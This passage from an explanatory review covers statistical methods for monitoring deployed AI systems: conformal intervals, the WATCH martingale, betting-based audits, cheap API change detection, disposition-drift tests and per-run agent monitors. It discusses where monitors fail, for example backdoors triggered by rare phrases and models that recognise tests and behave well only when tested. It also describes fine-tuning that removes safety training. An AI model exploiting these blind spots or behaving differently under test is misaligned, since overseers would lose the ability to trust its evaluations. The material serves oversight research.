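The online rule also needs feedback after every prediction on whether it was a miss. As the 2024 paper by Prinster and colleagues explains, weighting uses an estimate of the shift to adjust before the prediction, whereas the online rule responds to errors that have already reached someone. A hospital that learns each patient's diagnosis can supply this feedback. The shop, whose staff check 20 of 1,000 conversations a day, would need 500 days for 10,000 updates. If it counted unchecked replies as correct to speed this up, the level would keep rising and the agent would become less cautious for no reason.

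### Forecasting the scores of 50 agents

Feedback is plentiful when the quantity to predict is a published score. In the workshop poster *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) applied the online rule to 50 AI agents that they score every hour. Benchmark results make up 35% of the score, adoption (such as downloads and GitHub stars) 25%, and online sentiment and the health of the agent's software project 20% each. The researchers forecast each agent's score some hours ahead, with an interval meant to contain the actual score 80% of the time. A score outside its interval counts as an error, and the actual score becomes available automatically when the forecast period ends.

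New releases break exchangeability. In the poster's data, the adaptive intervals became 35% wider within six hours of a release of the coding agent Windsurf, then returned to normal over the next 48 hours. Ordinary conformal intervals stayed the same width, and their coverage (the share of scores that fell inside) dropped. In quiet periods, the adaptive intervals were only 8% wider than the ordinary ones.

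Coverage also varied between agents. It averaged 80.4% at the 24-hour horizon, and for 90% of the agents it was between 72% and 90%. Gao and colleagues report an average of only 64.6% for the 15 "volatile" agents, those on which online sources disagreed most. These figures are inconsistent, because if the other 35 agents were at about 80%, as stated, the overall average would be about 75%. The poster also gives two different counts, five and 11, of volatile agents below 75%. Calibrating the volatile agents separately raised their average to 80.4% but made their intervals 22% wider. The study shows that the online rule can follow a real stream with abrupt changes, but it doesn't test whether the rule detects an agent that has started to do its work badly. The score is based partly on popularity, so it could stay inside its interval even as the work got worse.

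The online rule has no built-in alarm. An operator could watch the error level and investigate when it stays low, but the guarantee does not limit how often this would be a false alarm.

### A martingale that adjusts first

Prinster and colleagues' method, WATCH, combines weighting with an alarm by replacing the p-values in a conformal test martingale with weighted ones. In the hospital example, nine calibration patients had nonconformity scores from 0.04 to 0.80, and a new patient with a score of 0.65 had a p-value of 0.2. Suppose she and the three calibration patients with the highest scores are elderly, and the share of elderly patients has since risen from a third to two thirds. Elderly patients then get a weight of 2 and the others 0.5, for a total of 3 × 2 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 = 11, including the new patient. Only one calibration score is at least as large as hers, and it belongs to an elderly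 patient, so the weighted p-value is (2 + 2)/11, or about 0.36. High scores are less surprising now that the hospital treats more elderly patients, so the bettor gains less from them.

The null hypothesis also changes from exchangeability to the combined claim that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and that the estimated weights correctly describe the new inputs.

Weighting too early would only add noise, so it begins only when a second martingale's wealth reaches a set level. This second martingale ignores the labels and scores each input by its distance to the nearest earlier one, which makes it sensitive to covariate shift alone. Before weighting begins, the main martingale uses equal weights. Afterward, a classifier estimates the weights and updates them with each new observation, and the main martingale stops adding observations to its calibration set. The alarm thresholds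 carry the same guarantees as for ordinary conformal martingales, with or without restarts.

The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| rises | no alarm | mild covariate shift, which the weights absorb |
| rises | alarm | covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| stays low | alarm | concept shift |

For the imaginary sepsis predictor, the first row corresponds to more young adults, the second to patients far older than those in the training data, and the third to the new microbial strain. The diagnosis is least reliable when both kinds of shift occur together. For example, a product launch brings the shop new questions and makes some old answers wrong. WATCH would label this an extreme covariate shift, and staff who trusted the label might collect more examples of the new questions but overlook the outdated answers.

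The main martingale also needs the true label of every observation, because it scores each one by the size of the prediction error. WATCH therefore doesn't solve the shop's shortage of labels. Only the input martingale can run on all 1,000 daily conversations, and it can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

### What WATCH absorbed and what it detected

The first experiment used a survey of medical spending in which the population shifted after the 500th of 3,000 observations. The researchers considered a shift harmless if prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time still did so, and in this case coverage rose. On average over 200 repetitions, the ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not. The weighted method's intervals also became narrower and more informative, because the new population was easier to predict.

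In the second experiment, Prinster and colleagues changed the brightness of images for a classifier. At the mildest level, with more than half of the images untouched, the ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm, while the weighted one stayed below its threshold. At a medium level, with 40% untouched, the weighted martingale's wealth grew but did not reach the threshold. At the strongest level, with 30% untouched, it raised an alarm. These results are averages over only five runs.

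The third experiment concerned concept shifts, which the monitor should detect quickly. It compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, set to track how often the prediction intervals missed the true value. The table shows the average detection delay, measured in observations, over 200 repetitions. The first two columns of results are for monitors with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the last two are for versions with restarts and an average run length of at least 20,000.

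| Dataset | WATCH | Risk monitor | WATCH with restarts | Risk monitor with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, WATCH detected shifts three to five times as fast as the risk monitor. This is the main evidence for the claim that tracking risk is slow. A tolerance cannot explain the difference, because Prinster and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. The risk monitor still has to allow for uncertainty about the risk before the shift, and it records only whether each interval missed the true value, whereas the martingale uses the size of every error. With restarts, WATCH was only 26% faster on one dataset, 8% faster on another and no faster on the third. Its remaining advantage is computing time, which for the risk monitor grows with the square of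 the number of observations. A version of the risk monitor that processed observations in batches of 50 ran faster but detected the shifts between 86 and 146 observations later than WATCH with restarts.

Ordinary conformal martingales, which don't use weighting, had almost the same delays in this experiment, as one would expect when the inputs have not shifted. The advantage of WATCH is therefore that it raises fewer needless alarms, and the evidence for this comes from tabular data and small image classifiers. Prinster and colleagues list language models and AI agents as future work.

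### The missing assumption

While revising the WATCH paper, Prinster and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to review the theory, and this led them to an error. The original paper claimed that weighted p-values are always independent when the weights are correct. The corrected version contains a counterexample with only three observations, in which each p-value is valid but the third depends on the second. The error matters because a martingale needs p-values that are independent as well as individually valid. If a low p-value tends to follow another low one, a bettor can wait for the first and then bet on the second, and she will make money even though the null hypothesis is true.

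It repairs the theorem with an assumption called bag sufficiency. Given the unordered collection of past observations, the next one must not depend on their order. A distribution that changes in response to the past can still satisfy this. For instance, when a program retrains on all its past data and then picks the next experiment, its choice may depend on the data but not on their order.

The covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests treats observations as independent, so it satisfies the assumption automatically. Prinster and colleagues conclude that their practical claims and experiments stand. The correction does narrow their broader claim that weighted martingales can monitor for departures from almost any pattern of change an operator expects. In a chat, the next message usually answers the last reply, so its distribution depends on that reply. A shop with an accurate model of how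 its conversations unfold could calculate correct weights from it and still have no guarantee against false alarms.

Even testing the simpler hypothesis has two more complications in practice. First, WATCH has to estimate the weights, and the null hypothesis includes their accuracy. If a shift is harmless but the classifier describes it badly, the resulting alarm therefore counts as correct. Second, once weighting begins, WATCH compares every new observation with the same calibration set. This makes the bets slightly unfair again, a problem that conditional conformal martingales correct by applying a penalty to each bet.

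### Harm that the adjustment hides

A system that adjusts to change may also adjust to a decline in quality. Suppose the shop's provider gradually replaces its model with cheaper ones, so that more of the agent's claims are false. With enough feedback, the online rule lowers the error level, which makes claim removal stricter and keeps the share of replies with a false claim near 10%. Customers get increasingly empty replies, but the one number that the method controls still looks fine. Control charts whose limits follow recent data have the same weakness.

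WATCH is less exposed to this, because a lasting change in the relation between inputs and labels violates its null hypothesis however slowly it happens. But a slow change can begin before the input martingale has triggered the weighting. Until then, WATCH keeps adding new observations to its calibration set, which contaminates the set.

Covariate shift poses a deeper problem, because the methods disagree about what counts as harm. After the product launch, the share of replies with false claims rose from 10% to 20%, although the agent answered each kind of question as well as before. If the weights correctly describe the new mix of questions, the null hypothesis of WATCH is true, and the weighted martingale should not raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas would call the same shift harmful at any tolerance below ten percentage points. Prinster and colleagues instead judge a shift by whether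 the prediction sets still contain the truth at the promised rate, and weighting ensures this by enlarging the sets when the inputs become harder.

A doctor who sees both labels in the set knows that the prediction is uncertain and can order a test. An agent that pays refunds has to choose one action, so a wider set doesn't help the customer unless the agent is programmed to stop and ask a person. An alarm on the share of conversations passed to staff, or on the share of claims removed, would show when the adjustment had reduced the system's usefulness too much.

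Another safeguard lets the system change but holds it to a limit that the changes cannot move. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) object that online methods such as that of Gibbs and Candès keep adjusting their threshold and so have "no certificate to preserve". Under Dubey and Huo's method, the operator may replace the model, the documents it searches or the threshold at any time, but must calibrate each new configuration on fresh labelled questions. This calibration yields an allowance, an upper limit on the rate at which answer sets miss the true answer. A bettor then bets as before against the current allowance, and her wealth carries over between configurations, so an upgrade cannot erase evidence of earlier trouble.

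Each allowance has a small chance of being too low, and these chances add up over many upgrades, as they do with daily significance tests. Dubey and Huo therefore divide one fixed error budget among all calibrations, including those whose results the operator discards. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most this budget plus the bettor's error budget, however many upgrades there are.

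They tested this by replaying a language model's scores on multiple-choice questions. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs whose shift a separate check had rated harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. When they replaced the model with a weaker one in another test, fresh calibration kept the miss rate at 8.9%, under the target of 10%, while a threshold based on the old model's scores let it rise to 15.4%. Even a lasting miss rate of 15.4% would not have breached the allowance in that test, which was 17.5% because it rested on only 100 calibration questions. A tighter allowance requires more labels, and the bettor needs the right answer to every question she bets on. The method also requires a finite list of possible answers, which rules out the free text that the shop's agent writes.

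## The case for re-testing the system on fixed prompts

Change detectors and risk monitors run on live traffic, where the users and the system can change at the same time. A rise in refunds, for example, could come from a faulty batch of kettles or from a change in the shop's agent. The shop can tell these causes apart by sending the agent the same test messages every week, each in a new session. A lasting change in the replies must then come from the model or the software around it.

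Fixed prompts also let the shop choose messages whose right answers it already knows, so it doesn't have to wait for labels. It can test an upgrade before any customer uses it. No test message depends on an earlier reply, so the observations are much closer to independent than the turns of a live chat. If a vendor updates a hospital's AI scribe, as UCSF's vendor did, the hospital could compare the notes that the old and new versions write from the same recorded visits.

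### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One of the eight tasks was to decide whether a number is prime, tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

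The prompt told the models to reason step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, writing 638 characters on average. In June, it wrote about four characters, usually just "No", and called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is right about half the time when half the numbers are prime. If the test had used only composite numbers, the June version would have scored over 99% and the decline would have disappeared, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester chooses. Performance on other tasks changed differently. For example, on questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

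Chauvin and colleagues point out that these versions were openly different. The comparison covers only two dates, and it shows what an announced update did but can't reveal a silent one. *ChatLog* (2023) repeated its questions to ChatGPT every month, and some of them every day. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. But frequent testing on whole benchmarks is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention that the DailyBench project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

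### An audit by betting

Repeated comparisons also require a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be due to chance. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) propose a betting test for this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They intend it for a regulator that certified a model and wants to check whether the public still gets the same one, and for a developer that keeps training a model and wants to check for side effects.

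The auditor needs a scoring function that gives every reply a number between 0 and 1, such as the estimated share of readers who would find it toxic. She draws a prompt from a fixed collection, sends it to both the certified model and the current one, and scores the two replies. Call the scores b and b′. A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

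(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, she retrains the network on all the scores so far, so that it would have won as much as possible, and draws the next prompt.

Suppose first that the tolerance is zero. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average whatever the network has learned, so the expected factor is 1 and Ville's inequality applies. If the distributions differ, the network can learn where they differ. For example, suppose the certified model gives a toxic reply to 10% of prompts and the current model to 25%, independently of each other, and the network assigns 0.2 to harmless replies and −0.2 to toxic ones. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.4 when only the current model's reply is toxic (22.5% of prompts) and by 0.6 when only the certified model's reply is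 toxic (7.5%). It typically reaches 20 after about 80 prompts.

The tolerance ε lowers the factor in every round by dividing it by e^ε. If the network's average advantage is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1, so the bets aren't expected to make money on differences within the tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.02 would lengthen the wait from 80 prompts to about 170.

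Richter and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) three small open models on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and compared ten altered versions of each with the original. For Llama 3, the audit detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and all five versions became more toxic on average. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences was the most toxic of the five, and more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. With a very small tolerance, the audit flagged all five in every run. These results support re-testing behaviour that an update was not meant to change.

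To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The audit raised one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for the other two models. A conventional two-sample test, repeated after each batch of 25 prompts, raised two for Llama 3, two for Gemma and none for Mistral. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, but 24 runs are too few to establish it. In two of the tests with a tolerance, the audit raised three false alarms in 24 runs. Even with a true rate of 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so these counts don't contradict the guarantee.

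The tolerance, ε, is hard to interpret. A hospital can interpret a tolerance of five more errors per 100 patients, but ε measures how well a particular kind of network could tell the two models apart. When Richter and colleagues estimated this distance for two of the altered models, the estimate kept rising as they added data, until they had used the entire dataset. So in a translation test, they set the tolerance to the amount of change that adding worked examples to the prompt would cause, and then replaced Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model. The audit raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

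Aya 23 translated much better, with an average quality score of 0.30 against 0.17. The alarm was still correct, because the audit tests for any difference between the two distributions of scores. A team that wants alarms only for declines could use the same prompts but bet on the error rate, as in the hospital's 10% game.

### Detecting a change from one token

The audit needs full replies from both models and a score for each. A company that only wants to know whether its provider has changed something can pay much less. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over several requests and measure how far the averages have moved since an earlier period. To check whether chance could explain the movement, they shuffle the responses from the two periods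 many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. The prompt can be unrelated to the company's work because further training usually changes all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five open models. Its score was the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The single-token test scored 0.915 and would cost $0.14 for a year of hourly use at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. A test built from 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 and would cost $332, while one that compares longer replies to 25 prompts scored 0.670 and would cost $146.

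Most providers don't return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, needs only the output token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie for the highest score. Suppose an update raises one of the tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. A low temperature thus makes a tiny change in the model obvious in its output, but only for border inputs. With any other prompt, the same token ranks first before and after the update, so the output stays the same.

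Rounding and fluctuations in the arithmetic make exact ties for the most likely token common enough to find by trial, though they should be almost impossible. The researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The monitor sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the answers with 50 stored ones per prompt. It scored 0.9 on altered open models, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. The best competitor that also uses only output tokens scored 0.61 at the same cost.

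Even when the model hasn't changed, a border input gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one day's result is weak evidence of a change. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, which happened when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

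Neither test measures quality, and new hardware can trigger an alarm as easily as a worse model can. Chauvin and colleagues argue that users deserve to know about any systematic change, and they see the test as a cheap first stage that triggers a fuller investigation. The shop could run it hourly and send its refund messages only after an alarm. The first stage would miss some faults, though. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. If such a bug affected requests at random, it would reach only two or three of the monitor's 15 daily queries.

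### How small a change can a test resolve?

A fuller investigation tests whether behaviour has become worse, but many studies leave out the margin of error in the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this with the method used to calibrate laboratory scales, which is to weigh the same object twice, then weigh known objects, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan defines dispositions as a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Two of the test sets have 30 questions each, in six wordings. One tests whether the model declines resources and powers that its task doesn't require, and the other tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set has 35 harmful requests. A second language model labels each reply, and drift is the change in the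 percentage of acceptable replies.

Kaplan first measures the noise by putting every question to the same model twice. Across 40 models and settings, the two readings on the first test set typically differed by about three percentage points, although nothing had changed. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. In a similar check in 2023, Chen and colleagues found that the same version's answers differed between runs in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. Kaplan also had the labelling model grade 600 replies a second time, and 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Most of the noise therefore comes from randomness in the tested model, and adding questions reduces it more than using a more accurate labelling model would.

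The smallest change that the instrument detects 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the instrument could detect a drift of about three points in Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to eight points when it did not. For Llama 3.1 8B, it could detect a drift of eight to 11 points. Rare faults are much harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. When the instrument finds no drift, it reports how large a drift it could have missed.

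The models tested were fine-tuned on medical advice, a chosen share of which was subtly harmful. The table shows Qwen's drift on the first test set, in percentage points, relative to a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −5 |
| 50% | −1 | −15 |
| 75% | −1 | −30 |
| 90% | −9 | −36 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 |

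With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice scored within three points of the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable replies far less often. Readings of its internal state had moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful version. If a team re-tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money, the test result no longer applies.

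When Kaplan ran the unmodified model on several servers, its readings varied by up to about three points, as much as the smallest drift the method can detect at best. A shop that compares this month's replies with last year's can't control which server it reaches. The method also uses a fixed sample size, so repeating it every week at the 5% level would produce more and more false alarms, like the hospital's daily significance test. Kaplan studied only two small open models and drift that he caused himself, not any provider's updates.

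### One model name, two months apart

Kaplan's example of an update by a provider comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories in 20-turn conversations. Each conversation began with one of 14 fixed openings, after which another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. Graders counted good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. When the researchers retested the same ChatGPT-5 endpoint two months later, they found "a complete reversal in behavior".

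This shows how quickly a safety result can become outdated while the model's name stays the same. It is not evidence of a secret substitution, because the endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, indicates that the model behind it may change. The evidence is weaker than a comparison on fixed prompts would be, because only the opening stays the same. Every later message depends on the previous reply, and the simulated user was a model hosted by an outside provider, which could also have changed. The grading was also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.41 between the two human graders' marks for individual behaviours.

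Kirgis and colleagues also compared the endpoint with the public chat website. OpenAI provides these endpoints for evaluating the chat models, so the two should have behaved alike. For the older ChatGPT-4o, bad behaviour was almost twice as intense through the endpoint as on the website, and the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The results of a fixed-prompt test therefore apply only to the route the tester used to reach the model, so the shop should send its test messages through the whole agent, including its system prompt and tools.

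### What fixed prompts miss

Re-testing on fixed prompts cannot detect shifts in real inputs. If a product launch brings more of the questions that the agent often gets wrong, more customers will receive false information, but the results on a test set with the old mix of questions won't change. The shop could draw new test messages from recent chats, but it would then have to run the old version on them too for comparison, and the provider may have withdrawn that version.

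The prompts may also miss the behaviour that changed. Richter and colleagues warn that their audit isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, where a rare phrase triggers bad behaviour. Adding more kinds of question helps only if the tester examines each kind separately. Kaplan tested seven dispositions in a preliminary run. The fully harmful version's overall score showed no detectable drift, although its score for declining unneeded resources and powers had fallen by about 18 points.

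A provider could recognise the test and return stored answers. Chauvin and colleagues think this is unlikely for their one-letter query, because discovery would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Prompts drawn at random from a large private collection are harder to anticipate than an "x" sent every hour. A provider can also block the test unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on one gateway, which ruled out the cheapest version of the test there.

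The model may also recognise the test. Two judge models rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, and the average was six out of seven. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which suggests that recognition didn't distort these results. But nobody had trained these models to behave well only when tested. For a model that does behave that way, Kaplan suggests using unpredictable questions drawn from real use, or readings of the model's internal state. A company that rents its model through an API can't take those readings.

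## The case for monitoring each run of an agent

Weekly test messages can show that the shop's support agent still handles refunds as it did last month, but they can't stop it from paying the wrong customer today. A monitor of live traffic can't either, because it raises an alarm only after several failures, and that alarm concerns the traffic as a whole. If the agent mishandles 5% of its 1,000 daily conversations, a monitor with a limit of 10% should not raise an alarm, although 50 customers a day get bad service. An operator who could tell that one of these conversations was going wrong would want to stop it, whatever the overall failure rate.

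Stopping a failing run also saves money, because the operator pays for every step. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents now run for hundreds of steps with little supervision, and that operators use turn limits and keyword filters to decide when to step in. These rules may stop runs that would have succeeded and let failing ones continue, and they don't limit how often either happens. Run monitors are meant to provide that limit.

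### The hypothesis that a run will end well

For each run, a run monitor tests the null hypothesis "this run will end well". A false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have ended well, and power is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. No evidence carries over from one run to the next, so a long series of good runs can't delay an alarm on a bad one.

The monitor learns from past runs whose outcomes are known. It needs one label per run and no labels for individual steps, but the shop has to decide what "ending well" means. The label should cover the tool calls as well as the final reply, because the reply can leave out a duplicate refund.

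False alarms accumulate over the steps of a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a false alarm rate of 5% per step would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. If the steps depend on one another, as they usually do, that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A run monitor therefore has to limit the probability of any alarm during a good run, however many steps the run takes.

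### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, do this with the help of a verifier, a model that scores the run after every step. The verifier can be a judge model that reads the run so far and states a probability of success. It can also be a process reward model, which its developers have trained to grade steps of reasoning. E-valuator does not take these scores at face value. It compares how often the sequence of scores so far occurs in bad runs and in good ones:

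M_t = p_bad(S_1, …, S_t) / p_good(S_1, …, S_t).

Suppose a verifier gives only high or low scores. A low score on the first step occurs in 10% of good runs and 40% of bad ones, so M_1 = 4. Low scores on both of the first two steps occur in 2% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, so M_2 = 10. The second low score is weaker evidence than the first because a verifier that scores the first step low will often score the second low for the same reason. If the scores were independent, the second low score would also have multiplied the ratio by 4, bringing it to 16. The ratio accounts for the dependence between scores because it uses the probability of the whole sequence.

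M_t is the wealth from the likelihood-ratio bet described earlier, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α on a good run is at most α.

The shop doesn't know the two probabilities, so it estimates their ratio with a classifier. For each step t, a logistic regression learns from past runs to predict, from the first t scores, whether the run ended well. If it gives a run a probability g of ending well, and a share π of past runs did so, then by Bayes' rule

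M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 80% of past runs succeeded, but only half of those with a low first score did. The ratio is then 1 × 4 = 4, as before. The second factor removes the effect of the agent's overall success rate. Without it, every run of an agent that usually fails would look suspicious from the start.

Each step needs its own classifier because the number of scores used as input grows from one at the first step to ten at the tenth. Later classifiers learn from fewer examples because only some runs last that long. After the last step for which the data contain both good and bad runs, E-valuator keeps using the last classifier.

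### Setting the alarm threshold

Errors in the classifiers can make the bet unfair, and then the threshold of 1/α no longer limits false alarms to α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from a second group of past runs, which were not used to train the classifiers. For each of these runs that ended well, they record the highest value of M_t. A new good run causes a false alarm only if its maximum exceeds the threshold, so they need a threshold that at most a share α of good runs will exceed.

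With α = 9%, a threshold that 9% of the recorded maxima exceed could be too low, because the sample may by chance contain few high maxima. A binomial calculation allows for this. Suppose there are 200 good runs, and the accepted probability δ of setting a threshold that more than 9% of all good runs would exceed is 1%. If 9% of all good runs would exceed some level, the chance that eight or fewer of the 200 exceed it is 0.5%, and the chance that nine or fewer do is 1.2%. So only eight maxima may lie above the threshold, which is then the ninth highest. The guarantee therefore requires a threshold at which only 4% of the calibration runs would have triggered an alarm, rather than 9%.

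With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration runs yield a threshold that at most a share α of good runs will exceed. The overall false-alarm rate is then at most α + δ, or 10% here. This guarantee holds for runs of any length and for any dependence between steps, but it requires the calibration runs to be independent draws from the same source as new runs.

The strictest available threshold is the highest recorded maximum. With n good runs, it is too low with a probability of up to (1 − α)^n. This must not exceed δ, which gives a minimum calibration size of

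n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Sadhuka and colleagues give nine tenths of the total false-alarm limit to α and one tenth to δ. The shop needs 49 good runs for a limit of 10% (α = 9%, δ = 1%) and 765 for a limit of 1% (α = 0.9%, δ = 0.1%). With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

These figures cover only the runs that set the threshold. In the experiments, half of the calibration runs went to the classifiers, so the totals are 98 and 1,530 successful runs. If staff check 20 conversations a day and 19 end well, the shop needs six days to collect the first number and 81 to collect the second. Because a reliable agent produces few bad runs, the shop would have only about six after six days. Three of those would go to the classifiers, which is hardly enough to estimate the ratio.

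Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration in a test of a web agent on business software. At 95% confidence, limiting the false-alarm rate to 10% takes at least 29 such cases, and limiting it to 5% takes 59. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao declined to report its false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

### Questions, mathematics problems and saved tokens

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and exam or trivia questions. Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools and had Claude Haiku 3.5 as their verifier. The third, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, had a process reward model as its verifier. In the main tests, they calibrated on a fifth of the runs and tested on the rest, over 50 random splits. Given one good run and one bad one, the verifiers scored the good one higher only 59% to 70% of the time,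 depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table shows the results for Aviary on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, alarm below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio with a randomised form of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
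| Raw score with a threshold set from good runs | 36% | 12% |

The first two methods flagged the most bad runs but exceeded the limit, though the second did so only slightly. E-valuator flagged more than twice as many bad runs as the other method that stayed within the limit. Few operators would accept a monitor that stops 31% of good runs, but E-valuator also stayed within the limit at every other level and on the other five sets of tasks. No other method that did so had higher power.

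A fifth method first corrected the scores so that, for example, 70% of the runs with a score of 70% ended well. It also failed to keep false alarms under the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues explain why with an extreme case. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 runs have a score of 0.5%, the other 1,000 have a score of 50%, and both scores are exactly right. The first group then has 495 good runs and the second has 500. An operator who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every run with less than a 1% chance of success. This stops 495 of the 995 good runs, or about half. The rule fails because it limits the chance that each stopped run is good, while the false-alarm rate is the share of all good runs that are stopped.

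E-valuator also raised alarms sooner. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took 5.5 steps on average to detect a bad run at a limit of 30%, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

The token savings on MATH look less impressive. With E-valuator, Claude Sonnet 4 used 84% of the original 381,804 tokens and solved 49% of the problems instead of 57%, which is 86% of its original accuracy. The other methods based on the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens for a similar result. But skipping 14% of the problems at random would also keep 86% of the accuracy and use about 86% of the tokens. The best result Sadhuka and colleagues report is better, with up to 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens on one dataset. This calculation counts every stopped run as a failure, but in practice the operator could pass those runs to a person or a stronger model.

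Many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first step matters a great deal. It could also mean that the verifier's scores partly reflected the problem's difficulty, in which case the monitor would tend to stop hard tasks rather than runs that had gone wrong.

### One threshold on the raw score

The last method in the HotpotQA table did very badly there, but *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar one for its simplicity. This monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a threshold λ, which is the same at every step. It doesn't need to estimate a ratio, so it can be calibrated without bad runs.

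They choose λ in two ways. The first, conformal risk control, takes the largest λ for which

(number of good calibration runs flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of good calibration runs and ε is the false-alarm limit. With 200 good runs and a limit of 10%, λ may flag 19 of them, whereas E-valuator's rule allowed eight. The minimum is also much lower, at nine good runs for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. In return, the limit holds only on average over calibration sets. The second way puts an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. The limit then holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets, as with E-valuator, and the threshold is more cautious.

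Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two forms of E-valuator. One form uses the threshold 1/α from Ville's inequality, and the other sets its threshold from good runs. All four monitors received the same scores.

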